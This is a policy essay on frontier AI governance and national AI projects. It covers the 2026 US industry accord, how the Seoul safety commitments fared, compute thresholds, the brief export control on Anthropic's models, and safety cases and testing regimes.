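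The text had no dates or penalties, and Trump called it morally binding. The companies have since agreed to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to hold the first board committee meetings by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

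*'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta proposed the accord and circulated the draft. The leaders of Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, but their companies did not sign. The accord therefore leaves out two of the largest sellers of computing time, including Amazon, whose cloud TII used to train Falcon-180B.

No national project is a party to the accord, though some could benefit from it. Meta, Google and Nvidia publish many of the base models that national teams adapt. If an auditor finds a flaw in one of their open models before release, a team in Taiwan or Greece starts from a safer model. But adaptation may undo this benefit. Continued pretraining weakened SEA-LION's ability to follow instructions, and it would probably also weaken a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Alibaba and Mistral, which also supply many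 of the base models, have not signed.

Another American arrangement is harder for outsiders to follow. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the administration agreed a voluntary framework for frontier models with leading AI companies and kept the text private, which annoyed smaller laboratories. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objects to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier systems, and asks the president to publish the framework. Secrecy can work when everyone concerned took part in the talks, but a new developer in Seoul or Zurich that wanted to meet the same standard could not find out what it is.

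### What became of the Seoul commitments

The broadest attempt to include national developers was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Six of them feature in the history of national models: Naver, G42, Cohere, TII, Mistral and Zhipu. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, that named the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable. Signatories also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep it below that level.

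Five months after Seoul, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) counted four published frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic, an American start-up that was not among the original sixteen companies. It omitted Naver, which had published one in June. Several more came out around the Paris deadline. The 2025 survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, listed twelve companies with frameworks, including ten of the original sixteen.

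| Signatory | On METR's 2025 list | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Naver | Yes | Disqualified from the Korean contest, planning a gigawatt data centre |
| G42 | Yes | Released K2 Think and Jais 2 with its partners |
| Cohere | Yes | Agreed to take over Aleph Alpha |
| TII | No | Released Falcon models of up to 34 billion parameters |
| Mistral | No | Signed the EU code, raised €3 billion |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | No | Listed its shares, released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 |

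The published frameworks differ a good deal. Naver said it would assess its models every three months, or sooner if their performance grew sixfold. G42 set capability thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks, with stronger safeguards for models that exceed them. Cohere focused more on harms its business customers might face, such as insecure code or leaked data, than on catastrophes.

Three of the six national signatories kept the promise, as did seven of the other ten. The difference is too small to mean much, but it is awkward that Zhipu, now one of the strongest open-weight developers, did not keep it. In December 2024 Zhipu did sign separate Chinese industry commitments, under which companies agree to testing and safety teams but not to thresholds that would halt a release.

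Mistral's omission may have been partly repaired, because the EU code commits any signatory with a systemic-risk model to write a safety framework and send it to the Commission, which does not have to publish it. TII's omission matters least for now, because its newer models are small. The pledge had no penalty and no body to check it, so all three companies could miss the deadline and face only some criticism.

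### The case for covering only a few

A regulator trying to prevent a catastrophe can reasonably start with the companies that have the most computing power. Dangerous new abilities tend to appear first in their models, which are already causing trouble. Mascellino links the accord's wording about models that hack into other systems to incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed in 2026. There is no known comparable incident involving a national model.

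The record of national projects supports governance built around a few laboratories. None of the 21 from-scratch projects in the CNAS index has come near the frontier, and a training run at California's compute threshold would cost nearly €200 million today, more than almost any of them has. Teams that adapt foreign models use even less compute.

Regulating only a few companies also has practical advantages. An agency with a few dozen specialists can get to know five companies well. If the same duties applied to every developer, they would take up much of the time of a university group like the one behind Apertus, whose model is much weaker than the leading ones.

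This reasoning is sound for the national projects but weaker for other developers. Governance built around a few laboratories misses companies that are mainly Chinese, with private or mixed funding, and whose models are within months of the leaders in ability. Compute is also an unreliable guide to ability, as the comparison of A.X K1 with Apertus showed.

### The case against

The most serious objection is that any fixed level of ability gets cheaper. Chips give 49 percent more computing per dollar each year, and better methods reduce the amount that a developer needs. Suppose those methods halve the compute required for a given ability every year, a round number chosen for illustration. The cost then falls by a factor of 1.49 × 2, or about 3, each year:

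after four years: €200 million / 3⁴ ≈ €2.5 million

compute needed: 10²⁶ / 2⁴ ≈ 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

On these assumptions, a model as capable as one at California's threshold today would need less compute in 2030 than Apertus did in 2025. Many national projects could afford to train it, and it would fall below the European threshold. As time passes, a fixed threshold therefore covers more models that are ordinary by the standards of the day and misses models with abilities that legislators once considered dangerous.

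The usual reply is that the world will adapt, because by 2030 the best models will be much stronger than today's and defenders will have used them for years to find and repair weaknesses. This is fairly convincing for cyberattacks, since a software company can issue a repair within days, but much less so for biological weapons, since vaccines and hospital capacity take years to build. How long the gap between leaders and followers needs to be therefore depends on the danger.

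Another concern is that most national projects publish their models' parameters. Once people have downloaded them, the developer can't withdraw the model or block a user, as a company selling access can. Anyone with modest computing power can also train away the model's refusals. The EU exempts open models below its systemic-risk threshold from some paperwork.

So far, national models have added almost nothing to what a malicious user could already get. Somebody who wants help with an attack will choose GLM-5.3 or Qwen over Apertus. The risk would increase if a national model became the best open model at something dangerous, and Korea's Motif 3 has come closest to that. Kan and colleagues estimate that computing for Motif 3 cost $15 million. If Motif had spent all of that on one run, at €4 per chip-hour and with the same computation per chip-hour as Soofi S, the run would have used about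 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the European threshold.

The White House can put informal pressure on Zuckerberg, but it has no such influence over strong companies outside the covered countries, such as Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot. European law applies to foreign companies that offer models in the EU, and the companies that host those models are even easier to regulate. Amazon's cloud, for example, has offered Z.ai's GLM-5.3 since October. But regulating hosts would affect ordinary business customers most, because an attacker can download a model's parameters and run them on rented or stolen machines.

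The last objection is that a system built around a few American companies encourages other countries to leave it. The events of June 2026 are the best test of this.

### Eighteen days without Fable

On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5, the US government placed both under export controls. Officials worried about jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training. Anthropic considered these jailbreaks minor and said rival models had the same weakness. The order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those employed by Anthropic. The company explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the order disproportionate.

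Allied governments reacted within days. Washington refused Britain's request for an exemption, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). At the G7 summit in France, Emmanuel Macron said that nobody would buy these companies' models if somebody could switch them off overnight, and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, asked for broad access. More than 170 technology executives signed a letter warning that the order took the best tools away from people who defend computer systems.

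The US government first let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a group of government-approved organisations, then lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). It had also asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

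The episode showed how much control a government can have when only a few companies make the best models. One order took two models away from users worldwide within hours because the models ran on machines that a single government could reach. No government could have done that to a model with published parameters. This control also causes resentment and gives other countries a reason to want models that Washington cannot control.

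Calls for more spending on national models followed immediately. *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) reports that people in India proposed a fund of $5 billion a year, which would be more than 20 times the yearly budget of the IndiaAI Mission. Others in the same debate wanted India to rely on open models instead. *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (Nam, 2026) reports that Korean experts urged their government to develop a national foundation model and use Korea's position in chip manufacturing as leverage. *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026) links fears over access to a faster push for a Korean model to defend critical infrastructure. The science minister later cited the power of Mythos when he argued for the $3.5 billion frontier programme.

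The Korean programme is the largest commitment that can plausibly be traced to the dispute, but the government had already been planning national models for a year. The dispute cannot have caused the growth in the CNAS index, because the latest data end in June 2026, less than three weeks after the order, and the number of from-scratch projects had been doubling every year before then. Of the 41 projects that governments started in the first half of 2026, CNAS classes 80 percent as infrastructure and 5 percent as data, which leaves about six for models.

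Fear of being cut off therefore leads governments to buy chips much more often than to train models, and American companies now sell products that address this fear. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) found Nvidia involved in "AI factories", data centres it designs as a package, in 25 countries. Microsoft and Amazon promise European customers that they will contest in court any order to suspend services there. Meinhardt and colleagues read this promise as an admission that the products are still subject to American law. A government that buys them still depends on American companies, though in a different way, and the purchase does not add a developer that anyone could regulate.

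### A scheme that needs few developers

Some proposals openly assume that there will be few developers. The clearest example is the work of Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, who want developers to write safety cases, which regulators of nuclear power and aviation already use. In a safety case, the developer explains why a particular use of a system carries an acceptable risk and gives evidence for each claim. A conventional rule only requires the developer to follow certain steps.

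A safety case takes a lot of work. In an example sketched by Buhl and colleagues, the objective is to keep the chance that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million a year. The developer would first argue that the model is too weak to cause such harm, then list the abilities it must lack for that to be true. Test results, expert opinions and reports from outside attackers would be used to show that it lacks each one. A reviewer would then look for gaps, and the company's management or a regulator would decide.

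Whether safety cases beat detailed rules depends on conditions, and Buhl and colleagues list six:

- experts cannot yet write reliable rules
- rules are hard to change once adopted
- developers know far more than regulators
- the activity is very risky
- few developers are covered
- those developers can afford the cost

Governance built around a few laboratories depends on there being few developers. That is probably the case now, because frontier AI takes so much computing, money and expertise, but it is unclear whether it will last. With few cases to read, a regulator spends less and can review each one promptly and thoroughly.

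Near the frontier, the record since 2024 has supported this assumption. If five developers each released three models a year, reviewers would have 15 cases. If they wrongly passed one case in 50, they would make a mistake about once every three years. With 100 cases a year, they would make two mistakes a year, and probably more because they would have less time for each case. If forecasts of the number of large models are right, a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP could bring reviewers 100 cases a year within a few years.

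The new entrants would also make the condition about cost harder to meet. OpenAI can pay a team to write safety cases, but Motif has fewer than 30 employees, and a research consortium may have none of its own. Exempting these developers because they are small would be a poor solution if their models were as capable as those that needed a safety case two years earlier.

Buhl and colleagues suggest part of a solution in their list of regulatory uses for safety cases. A regulator can learn from the leading companies' cases which precautions work and turn them into simpler rules for systems behind the frontier. The leading companies would do the laborious reasoning once, and a national project that later reached the same ability would follow a checklist. This works only if the precautions transfer. Many of the leading companies' safeguards depend on running the model on their own servers, where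 they can watch for misuse, so a project that publishes its model's parameters cannot copy them.

### Rules that would work either way

A rule is more robust if it works whether five or fifty organisations end up with powerful models. The simplest change would be to set the compute threshold relative to the largest training run, for instance by covering every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute. The rule would still cover few companies, and it would not cover any national model today.

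A threshold set relative to the largest training run can release developers from their duties even when their models are as dangerous as before. Such a threshold would have covered at least twelve developers in 2024 but about five in mid-2025, because xAI trained a much larger model. Regulators could avoid this by keeping a model covered once it qualifies. A relative threshold would also require them to know the compute of the largest run, which the leading companies no longer publish. The EU and California have instead chosen fixed thresholds that officials can revise. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold, and a California agency must review the state's definitions every year from 2027.

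Governments could also require computing providers to report very large training runs and check who the customer is. Training at 10²⁶ FLOP takes tens of thousands of chips for months, which a cloud company can hardly overlook. National projects are the easiest developers to monitor because a government often owns the machine, as with Apertus and BLOOM, or pays for its use. Monitoring becomes less effective as chips spread. Local telecom companies run many of Nvidia's AI factories, so the rule would have to bind operators in dozens of countries. Z.ai already serves one of its models on Chinese-made chips. Runs the size of Motif's would also be hard to distinguish from ordinary business use.

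Testing what a model can do is the most direct way to measure its danger. The American and British institutes tested GLM-5.2 without needing an agreement with Z.ai because its parameters were public, but by then the model was already in circulation. Testing an open model can prevent harm only if it happens before release, when the developer must cooperate. A regulator could use a low compute threshold to decide which models take a short screening test, and fully examine only those that do well on it. A threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would include A.X K1, Falcon-180B and Apertus but not Soofi S or Prelude. Weak models would finish the process in days, while strong ones would get a full examination even if they were trained with relatively little compute, which a compute threshold alone cannot ensure.

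Screening dozens of models takes many testers, and national projects could supply them. Their staff know how to train models, have access to public computers and speak languages that the leading companies test badly. Singapore's team already builds safety filters for its region's languages. In 2025 Singapore and Japan led an exercise in which the international network of AI safety institutes tested open models in ten languages. A project that has stopped pretraining can test models as well as one that continues, so the arrangement does not depend on how many developers survive. Britain made a similar choice in 2023, when it turned its plan for a national model into a testing institute.

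Countries would want something in return for accepting governance built around a few laboratories, most obviously reliable access to the best models. Stanford FSI describes a bargain in which the United States guarantees access in exchange for safety and security commitments. Countries would find that bargain harder to trust after June 2026, since Washington refused Britain's request for an exemption even though Britain runs the institute that tests American models before their release. The bargain is most attractive for countries that have something Washington wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy, and many governments care less about catastrophic risks than about jobs and dependence. Testing agreements might therefore begin with dangers those governments already recognise, such as attacks on banks and power grids, and with open models, which anyone can examine without Washington's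 permission.
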